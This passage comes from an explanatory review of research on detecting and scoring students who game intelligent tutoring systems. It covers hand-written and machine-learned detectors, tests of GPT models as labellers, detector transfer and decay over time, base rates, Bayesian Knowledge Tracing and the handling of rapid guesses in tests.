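Actions 2 to 4 match the pattern, so the clip counts as gaming. If the student had typed the same numbers but paused for 12 seconds before each entry, the rule would not have flagged her. She might have been checking each interval against the data, or guessing slowly while talking to a friend. The expert could not have told which from the log.

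Other people can inspect and argue about written rules. A designer who thinks five seconds is too generous for a one-digit answer can change the number and see which labels change. But the rules still come from one expert's judgement and carry over any mistakes in it.

### Asking a language model for the label

Text replays are already text, so a language model seems a natural choice for labelling them. In *Can GPT Detect Gaming the System in Text Replays?*, Maier and Baker (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ASSISTments clips that people had already labelled. Each prompt contained a definition of gaming, six labelled clips (half of them gaming) and a new clip to judge. Some prompts also listed ten gaming patterns from Paquette's work, and some asked the model to explain its answer.

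Only 59 of the 1,050 test clips showed gaming. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because a program that always answered "not gaming" would be right 94% of the time, yet have a kappa of zero. The best kappa was 0.171 for GPT-3.5 and 0.13 for GPT-4. Hand-written rules developed for the Cognitive Tutor and moved to ASSISTments had earlier reached 0.256 on the same data set, which isn't high either.

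A kappa of 0.171 is easier to interpret alongside the error rates, which imply that GPT-3.5 found 36 of the 59 gaming clips and also flagged 198 clips that the human coders had not considered gaming. If the human labels are right, about 85% of the clips it flagged were not gaming. It might still save time as a first filter, since a person searching for examples could read 234 clips instead of 1,050, but they would miss 23 of the 59 gaming clips.

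Including the expert's patterns raised GPT-3.5's kappa from 0.087 to 0.137 at the same sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Asking for an explanation as well lowered it to 0.113. Maier and Baker suspect that the models' training data contained little text resembling a log replay, a format that people read easily.

Both models were well behind the best available when the paper appeared in December 2025, and the gap has grown since. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a current model could do. They are a better reason to test any model against human labels before relying on it, and to report kappa or the two error rates.

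Language models can also be used to produce sentence embeddings, which turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Zhang, Baker and McLaren (2025), in *LLM-Based Approaches for Detecting Gaming the System in Self-Explanation*, compared this method with prompting for detecting gaming in the explanations that students typed in a mathematics game. The embedding method did better and was more conservative in applying the label. The result may not carry over to logs of clicks and pauses, though, because written explanations are much closer to ordinary prose.

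## Building a detector and checking that it holds elsewhere

People can label a few thousand clips, but a tutor in regular use logs far more activity than anyone could read. A detector labels automatically, so it can cover every action of every student. Its builders can easily check it against the original students. A designer also needs to know whether it works with other students, in other exercises and after the software has changed, and gaming detectors have often failed those tests.

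### Inferring single actions from a student's total

Baker, Corbett and Koedinger built a gaming detector in 2004. Their training data included classroom observers' records of how often each student gamed, but didn't identify which actions in the log were gaming. If observers saw a student gaming in one observation out of eight, the researchers still had to work out which of her 200 or so actions were gaming.

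They used a latent response model, which gives every action a hidden ("latent") label and checks whether the labels add up to roughly the right total for each student. Baker sets out the steps in his 2007 paper, where he applied the same type of model to off-task behaviour:

1. Describe each action by a set of numbers, called features. Baker used 26, including how long the action took, how that compared with other students' times on the same step, whether the answer was right, how likely the student was to know the skill, and how many errors and help requests she had made on that step in earlier problems.
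2. Multiply each chosen feature by a weight and add up the results. The sum can also include the square of a feature or the product of two features.
3. Label the action as an instance of the behaviour if the sum is above 0.5.
4. Calculate the percentage of each student's actions that have the label.
5. Compare these percentages with the observers' records, and adjust the weights to make the two agree as closely as possible across all students.

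An invented gaming model has two terms, 0.3*s* + 0.1*se*, where *s* is how much faster than average the student acted, in standard deviations, and *e* is the number of errors she has already made on the step. If she answers one standard deviation faster than average with no earlier errors, she scores 0.3, which the model counts as knowing the answer. If she acts at the same speed after three errors, she scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which the model counts as gaming. If the model labels 24 of her 200 actions as gaming, her predicted rate is 12%, close to the one observation in eight.

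Baker estimated that there were about ten trillion possible models with one to seven terms, too many for a computer to try. His program instead started with promising single terms and kept adding whichever term improved the fit most. It stopped when another term made the predictions worse for students outside the training data.

The method's weakness is that many different sets of labels produce the same total. A model could label the wrong 24 actions as gaming and still arrive at 12%. A good match with the observers' records is therefore stronger evidence that the detector can estimate how much a student games than that it can pick the right moment to interrupt her.

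In 2005, Baker, Corbett and colleagues reported an improved detector in *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*. The original had treated all gaming alike during training, but the new version was trained only on harmful gamers, the students whose gaming went with poor learning. This made it considerably better at distinguishing them from students who gamed without apparent harm.

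The paper measures success with A', the probability that a detector given one gaming student and one non-gaming student will correctly identify which is which. An A' of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the original students and lesson, A' was 0.85 for separating harmful gamers from students never seen gaming, and 0.96 for separating harmful gamers from harmless ones.

### Which data to hold out

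With so many candidate models, some will fit the training students by luck. Builders guard against this with cross-validation, in which they set aside part of the data, train on the rest, test on the part left out, and repeat until every part has served as the test. In the off-task study, the final model's estimates correlated with the observers' records at 0.62 for the students used to build it, but only 0.55 for held-out students.

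The check's reliability depends on how the builder divides the data. If she holds out a random tenth of all actions, almost every student will have actions in both the training and test sets. Suppose one boy games constantly and also takes about three seconds to find the Enter key. A flexible model can learn that three-second pauses mean gaming, and the boy's held-out actions will seem to confirm this rule even though it is useless for anyone else. For a claim about new students, the relevant sample size in the off-task study is its 429 students, not its 128,887 actions.

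In his retrospective, Baker argues that testing a model on held-out actions shows only that it works on new actions by the same students. He recommends holding out whole students, and considers holding out whole classrooms or lessons stronger evidence where researchers can manage it. Classmates share a teacher and can copy each other's tricks, so a held-out student may resemble the training students if her classmates are among them.

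### A new class and a new lesson

In the 2005 paper, Baker and colleagues tested both kinds of move, to new students and to a new lesson. For the new students, they recruited a 2004 cohort from the same suburban middle schools. They thought this cohort might game differently, partly because they had seen students teach each other new ways to game. The new cohort gamed 88% more often, and a smaller proportion of its gamers learned poorly. For the new lesson, they compared the scatterplot lesson with a geometry lesson on the surface area of solids, using only the 2004 students.

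| Trained on | Tested on | A', harmful gamers against non-gamers | A', harmful against harmless gamers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scatterplot, 2003 | Scatterplot, 2003 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Scatterplot, 2003 | Scatterplot, 2004 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Scatterplot, 2004 | Scatterplot, 2004 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Scatterplot, 2004 | Scatterplot, 2003 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Scatterplot, 2004 | Geometry, 2004 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
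| Geometry, 2004 | Geometry, 2004 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Geometry, 2004 | Scatterplot, 2004 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The detectors lost some accuracy with new students but remained useful. With a new lesson, they were not significantly better than chance. These figures are rough because observers saw only 64 students gaming across the two cohorts, and not all of them were harmful gamers. If a test included 20 harmful gamers and 100 non-gamers, an A' of 0.76 would have a margin of error of about 0.13. That is too wide to tell exactly how much accuracy the detectors lose with a new cohort, but the gap between 0.92 and 0.55 is unlikely to be noise.

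The classroom observers would not have predicted this, because they noticed no substantial difference between the gaming in the two lessons. The signs that best identified harmful gamers also sound alike. In the scatterplot lesson, they were several quick actions in a row, a high error rate on skills that involve pop-up menus, and quick actions on steps that need a number. In the geometry lesson, they were repeated help requests on skills the student had often got wrong, several very brief help requests in a row, and several very quick errors in a row.

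A person recognises all of these as someone rushing to the answer, but the detector relies on particular signs, some of which depend on the interface. Errors on pop-up menus, for example, can't reveal gaming in an exercise without pop-up menus. The six best signs from the scatterplot lesson had an average correlation of 0.06 with gaming in geometry, and the six best from geometry averaged 0.09 in the scatterplot lesson. Choosing different signs from the same shortlist would therefore not have helped much.

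A detector trained on both lessons together worked in both, with A' values of 0.82 and 0.77. But when Baker and colleagues applied it to the 2003 students, its A' was 0.54, even though those students had used the scatterplot lesson, which was in its training data. The detector trained on that lesson alone had an A' of 0.77 with the same students. The combined detector may have learned separate signs of gaming for each lesson instead of signs common to both.

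Later work did better. Paquette, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models*, credit a 2008 version of the detector with generalising across lessons of the same tutor. By then Baker's group had found that training on several lessons helped by more than the extra data alone would explain. This may be because variety forces a model to drop signs that work in only one lesson. But the lessons all came from one family of software, which graded steps and gave hints in much the same way throughout.

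### Do hand-written rules travel better?

Paquette and colleagues based their rules on how an expert coder recognises gaming, so the rules might depend less on the details of one lesson. They identified 19 ways the expert interpreted students' actions and combined these into 13 patterns. In one pattern, the student enters a wrong answer and quickly tries it again in a different step, where it is also wrong.

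The rules agreed with the expert's labels on held-out algebra-tutor clips with a kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.24 for an earlier machine-learned detector for the same tutor. Paquette and colleagues then tried to improve on the rules by having a computer recombine the expert's interpretations. One learned model looked for new sequences, another counted how often each interpretation occurred in a clip, and a third combined the two. They applied all of them, without retraining, to the scatterplot lesson and to ASSISTments.

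| Detector | Kappa, algebra tutor | Kappa, scatterplot lesson | Kappa, ASSISTments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Learned sequences | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Learned counts | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Sequences and counts combined | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Learned sequences were clearly better than the rules in the algebra tutor, but not in the other two tutors. Paquette and colleagues suggest that machine learning may have fitted the models too closely to the system that supplied the training data. But in ASSISTments the rules were no better than the best learned models. Every detector was also weaker there than in the scatterplot lesson, which runs on the same platform as the algebra tutor. The scatterplot test was easy, because it included only clips on which two coders agreed, and very small, with only 19 clips that showed gaming.

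Kappa makes the learned models look worse than they were. In one ASSISTments sample, which kept the tutor's natural mix of short and long clips, the combined model had a kappa of only 0.12, against 0.46 in the algebra tutor, but its A' fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. The model still tended to rank gaming clips above the others, but the cut-off that had worked in the algebra tutor no longer did. Someone adopting this detector might therefore need only enough labelled clips to choose a new cut-off, which is much less work than building another detector. The sample had only 18 gaming clips, so the 0.89 needs confirming before anyone relies on it.

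In some software, the shortcuts are different. SQL-Tutor, which teaches a language for querying databases, checks a submitted answer against many small constraints instead of leading the student through graded steps. It releases help in levels and does not keep a whole sequence of hints available. Baker, Mitrović and Mathews (2010) found in *Detecting Gaming the System in Constraint-Based Tutors* that some students got answers by rapidly resubmitting the same attempt or a blank one. A rule that looks for rapid clicks on a hint button would miss this.

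They labelled new text replays and trained a detector for SQL-Tutor. It accurately identified gaming in sequences of submissions and estimated how much each student gamed, but had only limited success in telling types of gaming apart. The same definition of gaming applied to the new software, but someone had to look at how students used this particular tutor to work out which actions counted as gaming.

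### Allowing for context

Another weakness of hand-written rules is that they treat a sequence of actions the same way wherever it occurs. When Huang and colleagues applied the 13 patterns to their algebra tutor, the rules flagged 18% of the average student's actions, compared with 3.5% and 6.8% in earlier studies of other mathematics tutors. Researchers can see a jump like that before labelling any clips, and it is a warning that the detector may not fit its new setting. Much of the excess came from exercises with drop-down menus.

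In 2022 Huang, Dang and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, kept the rules and put a second model on top of them. Item response theory is a way of scoring tests that allows for the difficulty of each question. A candidate who answers ten hard questions correctly gets a higher ability estimate than one who answers ten easy ones. Huang and colleagues treat gaming similarly, so that a student gets a higher estimate for gaming where few others do. The model is:

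log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* + format + pre-test + practice

Here *p* is the probability that the rules flag an action, and *θ* is the student's tendency to game. The other terms represent the exercise format, the student's pre-test score and how much practice she has had with that format. The full model also lets the effects of pre-test score and practice differ between formats.

The published estimates imply that the rules would flag a typical student with average scores and practice on about 11% of actions in text-box exercises, 27% in one kind of menu exercise and 3% in table exercises. A detector that simply counts flags would ignore these differences. It would give the same rating to two students flagged on 20% of their actions, even if one did only those menu exercises and the other did only table exercises. Yet the first student's odds of a flag are about two-thirds of the typical odds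 for her format, while the second student's are about nine times the typical odds for his. The fitted model would pull both estimates somewhat towards the average.

*Using response times to model student disengagement* had already applied item response theory to a related problem. Its model uses a question's difficulty, the response time and whether the answer was correct to estimate the probability that a student is actively trying to answer. The data came from 231 students. The model by Huang and colleagues instead starts from the output of an existing gaming detector. They point out in their 2023 paper that any detector that labels single actions can supply this input, so the method requires no new human labels.

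The adjustment revealed a weak link between gaming and poorer learning in the first experiment, and Huang and colleagues then tested it in two more. The correlation with learning gains went from −0.04 to −0.20 in the second and from −0.29 to −0.36 in the third. For the original version of the tutor, the adjusted measure still had a correlation of only −0.02 in the first experiment, so they looked at each of the 13 patterns in each exercise format and kept only those associated with less learning. The correlation then became −0.23. But they had chosen the patterns by their link with learning in the same students, so a more negative correlation was almost certain. They leave further testing of this refinement to future work.

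The choice of measure can change an experiment's conclusion. Each of the three experiments compared the original tutor with a redesigned one. Under the unadjusted rules, the redesign increased gaming in the first experiment and reduced it in the second, but under the adjusted measure it made no significant difference in either. In the second experiment, the heavily flagged menu formats made up 31% of the work in the original tutor but only 6% in the redesigned one, which would explain why the rules flagged less in the redesigned tutor.

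Huang and colleagues conclude that the adjusted measure is more accurate, but that depends on what it is used for. It is fairer for comparing students, because it allows for the exercises each one happened to get. However, if menus do lead students to guess, removing them reduces gaming, and a measure that adjusts for format will hide the improvement. The adjustment also defines gaming relative to what other students do. If nearly everyone guesses their way through a menu, the model counts guessing there as normal, even though a correct answer from that menu is poor evidence of any student's skill. A test designer would probably want both measures, the adjusted one to describe students and the raw one to find weak exercises.

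### Sixteen years later

A detector can lose accuracy even within the same tutor as the tutor changes. In *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* (2022), Levin, Baker and colleagues trained detectors on Cognitive Tutor data from 2005 and tested them on data from 2021, by which time the software had become MATHia. They call the loss of accuracy "detector rot". Developers often re-estimate a tutor's model of student knowledge, which takes only ordinary logs, but they rarely retrain a gaming detector, because that requires new human labels.

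The tutor had changed a good deal between 2005 and 2021. By 2021, students had to wait a few seconds between hints. Asking for any hint on the first attempt at a step had counted as an error in 2005, but by 2021 only asking for the bottom-out hint did. The tutor also recognised more mistakes as common misconceptions.

The older data set had 18,737 labelled clips. For the newer one, a coder labelled 594 clips in the same way and found gaming in 31. The researchers compared four learning methods. A decision tree sorts clips through a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest averages many such trees, and XGBoost builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The fourth was a neural network. For tests within one period, each student's clips all went into either the training set or the test set. The table shows A', which the paper calls the "area under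 the ROC curve".

| Method | Trained and tested on 2005 | Trained and tested on 2021 | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

A builder who had all four methods in 2005 and followed good practice would have chosen the random forest, because it did best on held-out students. By 2021 it would have done no better than chance. Holding out students protects against learning the habits of particular students, but not against learning patterns specific to one version of the software, and all of these students used the same version.

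XGBoost did worse than chance, ranking a gaming clip below a non-gaming one about two times in three. Random guessing would do so only about half the time, so some of the signs XGBoost relied on had probably reversed their meaning. Levin and colleagues found that the 2005 XGBoost model depended heavily on how the tutor had classified each answer, including whether it recognised an error as a common misconception. An unrecognised error is more likely than a recognised one to be a guess rather than an honest mistake. As developers added misconceptions to the list, the same wrong answer could move from unrecognised to recognised. The decision tree used a wider range of features, including the estimate of the student's knowledge. Levin and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but say they can't tell which changes were responsible.

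They advise using newer methods cautiously and checking them more often. The drops for the three complex methods are too large to blame on the small sample. The evidence that the decision tree stayed accurate is weaker. With only 31 gaming clips, the 95% confidence interval for its 0.72 runs from about 0.61 to 0.82, so it could have lost a fair amount of accuracy undetected. Results from one tree in one tutor also can't show that simple models generally stay accurate longer. The study does support labelling a few hundred fresh clips after any major change to the software, since 594 were enough to expose three broken detectors.

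### How often a flag is right

A detector with a good A' can still be wrong about most of the students it flags. A' measures how well the detector tells apart two students when one is gaming and the other is not, but in a real class most students are not gaming.

Two other numbers are needed here. Sensitivity is the proportion of gaming cases that a detector flags, and specificity is the proportion of non-gaming cases that it leaves alone. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, and that 10% of 1,000 clips show gaming:

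| | Gaming | Not gaming | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 765 | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 215 flagged clips, or about 37%, show gaming. Non-gaming clips outnumber gaming clips nine to one, so most of the flags are wrong even though the detector wrongly flags only a small share of the non-gaming clips. If 5% of clips show gaming, as in the MATHia data, the share of flags that are correct falls to about 22%. At 10% prevalence, specificity would have to rise to about 98% for four in five flags to be correct.

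Waiting for a second flag before acting would help. If the detector's errors were independent, 76% of the clips flagged in two separate checks would show gaming. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A student who types quickly because she knows the material may trigger false alarms on consecutive steps for the same reason.

Baker points out that a detector can monitor every student all the time, which no teacher can do, and that it need not be perfect if the software's response allows for mistakes. Offering another exercise takes up a few minutes of a wrongly flagged student's time, while a mark on her record could harm her much more.

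The same detector can estimate how common gaming is, even though most of its flags are wrong. It flagged 21.5% of the clips in the example. It would have flagged 15% if no clips contained gaming and 80% if all of them did. The true rate is therefore (21.5 − 15) / (80 − 15), or 10%. But this works only if the error rates stay the same. If the specificity in a new lesson is 80% instead of 85%, the detector will flag 26% of clips, and the same calculation will give 17% even though the true rate is still 10%. A designer who compares two lessons this way could easily mistake a difference in the detector's accuracy for a difference in how often students game.

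### Students who learn to avoid the detector

In these tests, students gained nothing by avoiding detection. That changes once the software responds to the detector, as it did with Scooter the Tutor, an on-screen character that reacted to gaming. A student who notices that quick answers bring an unwelcome response can count to six before each guess and still do no mathematics. She doesn't need to know how the detector works, since she can learn by trial and error what sets it off and then tell her friends.

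A fall in flags after such a response begins is therefore hard to interpret, because students may have stopped gaming or may only have learned to game more slowly. Classroom observers could help distinguish the two, as could a test outside the tutor, where slower guessing would not improve a student's marks. Baker notes in *Closing the Loop* that simply making gaming harder, for instance with delays between hints, appears to have led students to find new strategies. Several systems that detected and responded to gaming reduced it, and some also improved learning. The learning gains are more convincing, because students can't produce them by hiding from a detector.

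Baker and colleagues had already warned in their 2005 paper that if a tutor's response gives students an incentive to game the detector as well, the detector "will quickly become ineffective". They concluded that the software has to respond so that using it properly is in the student's own interest.

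## Choosing a scoring rule that does not credit the unintended route

If a tutor gives a copied answer as much credit as one the student worked out, students who only want to finish have a reason to copy. Changing the scoring rule can remove some of that reward without a gaming detector, but every rule introduces its own errors in measuring what students know.

### What a guesser earns on one step

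Suppose a step has four options, one of them correct, and a student picks at random without reading the question. The tutor lets him keep trying until he is right.

Completion scoring gives a student credit for every step he finishes, however many tries he takes. A student who guesses among four options without repeating a wrong answer needs 2.5 tries per step on average and never more than four, so he scores 100%, the same as a student who knows the material perfectly. A student who copies every answer from the bottom-out hint also scores 100%.

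First-attempt scoring gives credit only when the student's first action on the step is a correct answer. The guesser now averages 25%, and the student who goes straight to the hints gets nothing. Luck matters less as the number of steps grows. Over 40 steps, about 95% of pure guessers would score between 12.5% and 37.5%. A designer can also rescale the result using (score − 0.25) / 0.75, so that guessing earns zero on average and a raw score of 70% becomes 60%.

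The drawback of first-attempt scoring is that it ignores everything the student does after the first attempt. A student who answers wrongly, reads the tutor's message and corrects her mistake gets the same zero as one who clicks through the other options. The rule also gives students a reason to avoid asking for help.

MATHia's softer rule counts only the bottom-out hint as an error, so a guesser can use the earlier hints without penalty, and they can still help. In the peanut butter problem, a hint that lists the numeric columns would rule out the brand name and raise the guesser's chance of picking the right axis label from one in four to one in three.

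### A running estimate of the skill

Cognitive Tutors don't simply add up first attempts but feed each one into Bayesian Knowledge Tracing. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, describe the calculation, which needs four numbers for each skill:

- *L*, the probability that the student already knows the skill
- *G*, the probability of guessing correctly without knowing it
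- *S*, the probability of slipping, or making an error despite knowing it
- *T*, the probability of learning the skill from one opportunity to practise it

After a correct answer, the probability that the student knew the skill is:

*L*(1 − *S*) / [*L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*]

After an error, it is:

*LS* / [*LS* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *G*)]

The tutor then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill. If the result of the formula is *K*, the new estimate is *K* + (1 − *K*)*T*, which becomes *L* for the next step.

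Suppose *L* starts at 0.40, with *G* = 0.25, *S* = 0.10 and *T* = 0.10. A correct first attempt gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.15) = 0.71, and the allowance for learning raises this to 0.74. A second correct answer raises the estimate to 0.92 and a third to 0.98. Corbett and Anderson's programming tutor treated a skill as mastered at 0.95, so three correct answers would be enough.

A student who guesses at random gets the first three steps right one time in 64. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would require a fourth correct answer and cut that chance to one in 256. But a tutor that keeps assigning problems until the estimate passes the threshold gives the student many more chances. With these values, four correct guesses in a row raise the estimate above 0.95, however low it was before. Getting four in a row takes 340 steps on average, and few students would keep guessing for that long.

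A student who remembers the answers to repeated problems passes every time. The model gives a student without the skill only a 25% chance of answering correctly, but this student is always right. Raising the passing threshold only makes him repeat a few more answers, so the tutor has to give him problems he hasn't seen.

Hint abuse has the opposite effect. It would inflate a completion score, but here it makes the tutor underestimate a student who knows the skill and is only in a hurry. If the tutor counts a hint as an error, a single hint on the first step gives a mastery estimate of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.45) = 0.08, or 0.17 after the allowance for learning. The student then needs four correct answers to pass 0.95, so she reaches mastery after five steps instead of three.

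There is also some evidence that "mastered" does not mean the same thing for every student. In Corbett and Anderson's study, 25 students learned to program in Lisp with a tutor that set extra exercises until every estimate reached 0.95. They needed between 1 and 49 extra exercises, and 23 on average. Students who needed more exercises tended to do worse on the quiz (a correlation of −0.44, after −0.52 in an earlier assessment). If all of them had reached the same level, the number of exercises they needed should not have predicted their scores.

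With so few students, the 95% confidence interval for the −0.44 correlation runs from about −0.71 to −0.05. The quiz also used a different coding environment, which may have been harder for slower learners. Another possible reason is that the tutor overestimated students who made many errors, because it used the same four numbers for everyone. Corbett and Anderson did not look at gaming, but the same problem would affect a student who games, because the model applies the normal learning rate to each of his steps. A designer can at least record how many exercises each student needed, in addition to whether the student reached mastery.

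### Did gaming explain low predictions of exam scores?

Because first-attempt scoring can underestimate students who game, a tutor's predictions of their exam results should be too low. Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger checked for this effect in ASSISTments in their 2005 paper, *Looking for Sources of Error in Predicting Student's Knowledge*. The 68 students they studied had each spent about 40 minutes on the tutor and done about ten problems. To predict each student's score on the Massachusetts state mathematics test, they took the proportion of problems the student answered correctly without help and multiplied it by 54, the maximum score. The predictions correlated at 0.7 with the real scores but were 9 points too low on average.

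The researchers had no classroom observations of gaming, so they looked for signs of it in the logs. They tried eight measures, including how often a student answered again within four seconds, asked for a hint before trying, or went straight to the last hint. Prediction errors tended to be largest for students with low predicted scores, so the researchers adjusted for the predicted score before looking at the 38 students whose real scores were still higher than expected.

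None of the eight measures significantly predicted the remaining error. The strongest was the average number of attempts, with a correlation of 0.25, and four correlated in the unexpected direction. Feng and colleagues called this a null result and wrote that they could "neither replicate nor contradict" the 2004 classroom study.

The study had little chance of finding an effect. With 38 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.32 to be significant, before correcting for the number of measures tried. The prediction is also very noisy because it is based on only ten problems. For a student who would get half of such problems right in the long run, its standard error is about 8.5 points on the 54-point scale. The adjustment may also have hidden part of the effect, because gaming would lower the predicted score too.

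Gaming may also have had little to do with the 9 points. The state test awards up to four points for each open-response question, so students can presumably earn partial credit, whereas the predictions treated each tutor problem as either right or wrong. The result doesn't justify adding points to the scores of students who appear to game.

### When gamed records train the model

Gaming could also affect students who never do it, because developers estimate a tutor's guess, slip and learning values from the records of many students. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, simulated this by altering 5%, 25% or 50% of the training data from ASSISTments and a Cognitive Tutor. They trained Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a logistic regression and a neural network on the altered data, then tested how well each model predicted answers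 in unaltered data.

They measured success with A', which here shows how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones.

| Simulated behaviour | Change to the training data | Average change in A' |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | Correct answers become errors | −15.2% |
| Hint abuse | Several quick hint requests, often followed by a correct answer | −1.8% |
| Systematic guessing | Quick errors followed by a correct answer | About 0% |

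These are relative changes, so a fall of 15.2% would take a model from 0.80 to about 0.68. The largest reported fall was 28%, for the logistic regression with half the data altered.

The result for random guessing is partly a product of how the simulation was designed. A real guesser on a four-option step is right a quarter of the time, but the simulation only turned correct answers into errors. Changing many labels in one direction will damage almost any model. The hint-abuse figure comes from ASSISTments alone, and the simulation recorded the copied answers as correct, whereas many tutors would count them as errors.

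The near-zero result for systematic guessing is also a concern, because a model can predict well without measuring anyone's skill if it learns that a correct answer often follows errors. Liu and colleagues regard the small effect as partly a failure to notice bad data. They leave the effect on mastery estimates to future work, so the study doesn't show how much gaming raises or lowers a student's own score. A designer who wants to know that needs an external criterion, because accurate predictions inside the tutor don't answer the question.

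### Three ways to treat a flagged answer

A designer with a detector or a simple time limit must also decide what to do with the answers it flags. Suppose a student's estimate is 0.40 and she gives a correct first answer so quickly that the detector flags it as a guess.

| Treatment | New estimate | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep it as correct | 0.74 | It is as good evidence of skill as any other correct answer |
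| Count it as a failure | 0.17 | She would have got the step wrong if she had tried |
| Drop it | 0.40 | Neither the answer nor her decision to guess adds anything to what her other answers show |

Dropping the answer here also leaves out the allowance for learning. That seems reasonable because Gong and colleagues estimated that students learn little while gaming.

Most of the evidence on these treatments comes from ordinary multiple-choice tests that have no consequences for the student. Some students answer too quickly to have read the question, a behavior test researchers call rapid guessing. This usually isn't gaming, because the students are trying to finish the test, not to score well. But the tester faces the same choice about what to do with their answers.

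The effort-moderated model, introduced in *An Application of Item Response Time* (2006), uses a different formula for rapid guesses. Wise and Kingsbury (2015), in *Modeling Student Test-Taking Motivation in the Context of an Adaptive Achievement Test*, applied it to mathematics tests taken by 285,230 American students. They classified an answer as a rapid guess if it took less than 10% of the average time for that question, with a maximum cut-off of 10 seconds. The probability of a correct answer is then:

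- for a slower answer, e^(*θ* − *b*) / (1 + e^(*θ* − *b*)), where *θ* is the student's ability and *b* is the difficulty of the question
- for a rapid guess, 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of options

The formula for a rapid guess does not include ability, so the model effectively leaves the answer out when estimating ability.

This depends on two assumptions. One is that rapid guesses contain no information about ability, and the data support it well. Most questions had five options, so chance was about 20%, and students got 21% of their rapid guesses right, compared with 52% of their other answers. When ninth-graders were divided into five ability groups, every group got 22% or 23% of its rapid guesses right.

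The other assumption is that students made a proper effort on all the remaining answers. Wise and Kingsbury found that even after six rapid guesses, students got 53% of their slower answers right. But the test was adaptive. Students who did badly were given easier questions, with a target of about 50% correct, so students who were trying less hard could still have reached roughly that figure. Wise and Kingsbury also compared their data with a simulation in which students made a real effort on every slower answer, and the results were very similar.

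Wise and Kuhfeld (2020), in *Using retest data to evaluate and improve effort-moderated scoring*, made a more direct check using students who retook a test soon afterwards and showed a different amount of disengagement. Dropping rapid guesses removed only about a third of the resulting score distortion. Longer time cutoffs, which flag more answers, removed two-thirds or more. Wise and Kuhfeld conclude that some slower answers also reflect less than full effort. Dropping the obvious guesses therefore helps, but the remaining score can still be too low.

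### What dropping answers costs

Wise and Kingsbury also simulated tests in which they knew each student's true ability and both assumptions held. Ten points on the test's scale equal one unit of *θ*.

| Share of answers that were not rapid guesses | Average underestimate, guesses kept | Average underestimate, guesses dropped | Standard error, guesses kept | Standard error, guesses dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
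| Under 50% | 16.1 points | −0.1 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 70–80% | 3.9 points | −0.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 80–90% | 2.0 points | 0.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Dropping the guesses almost eliminates the bias, or average error, but each score is less precise because it uses fewer answers. Keeping the guesses gives misleadingly small standard errors, since they ignore the bias. Among students who guessed on more than half the test, the 95% confidence interval contained the true ability only 16% of the time when the scoring kept the guesses, compared with 95% when it dropped them.

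A run of rapid guesses also leads an adaptive test to offer questions that are far too easy, and these reveal little about a student who starts trying again. In a further simulation, Wise and Kingsbury left the running estimate of the student's skill unchanged after each rapid guess. In the three worst cases, the standard error fell from 37–56 points to 11–14. A tutor could likewise freeze its skill estimate after a flagged answer and give the student a new problem.

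The correction for rapid guessing should apply to each answer rather than to each student. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing in Plausible Values* (Welling, Zink and Gnambs, 2026) simulated two groups whose average abilities differed by one standard deviation. In the hardest case, 15% of all answers were rapid guesses and the abler group guessed more often. Ignoring the guesses made the difference between the groups look about 0.15 standard deviations too small. Labelling each student as engaged or disengaged and adjusting for that label barely helped, but dropping the individual rapid guesses reduced the error to about 0.03.

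In their real data, from 478 former university students, 32% to 34% of the flagged answers were correct, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A few may have been honest answers from people who read quickly, but with only about 170 to 200 flagged answers, the difference from chance is uncertain.

### Failure or missing data?

Counting flagged answers as failures is harsher, but it may be more accurate in some tests. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* (Deribo, Goldhammer and Kroehne, 2022) compared the treatments using an external criterion, students' average grades. German university students took a computer-literacy test either under supervision or alone online, and reported their grades half a year later. Among the supervised students, 0.6% made at least one rapid guess, compared with 6.6% of those online.

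| Setting and treatment | Change in grade per unit of measured ability | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised, all answers kept | −0.053 | 0.02 |
| Online, guesses kept | −0.027 | 0.36 |
| Online, guesses dropped | −0.056 | 0.07 |
| Online, guesses counted as failures | −0.065 | 0.03 |

Lower grades are better in Germany, so a negative number means that more able students got better grades. For the online group, the result was significant only when guesses were counted as failures, but dropping the guesses gave almost the same number as the supervised test. The 95% confidence intervals for the three online results overlap heavily. Test scores explained less than 0.3% of the variation in grades among the online students, and the researchers estimated 58% of the grades because students had not reported them. The study gives some reason to correct for rapid guessing, but it can't show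 which correction is better.

The better choice depends on why students take the shortcut. *Treating Noneffortful Responses as Missing* explains that dropping guessed answers need not bias the results even if weaker students guess more often, as long as the scoring model can account for the difference. For example, their other answers may already show that they are weaker. Dropping guessed answers causes bias if students guess specifically on questions they would have got wrong and nothing else in the data reveals this.

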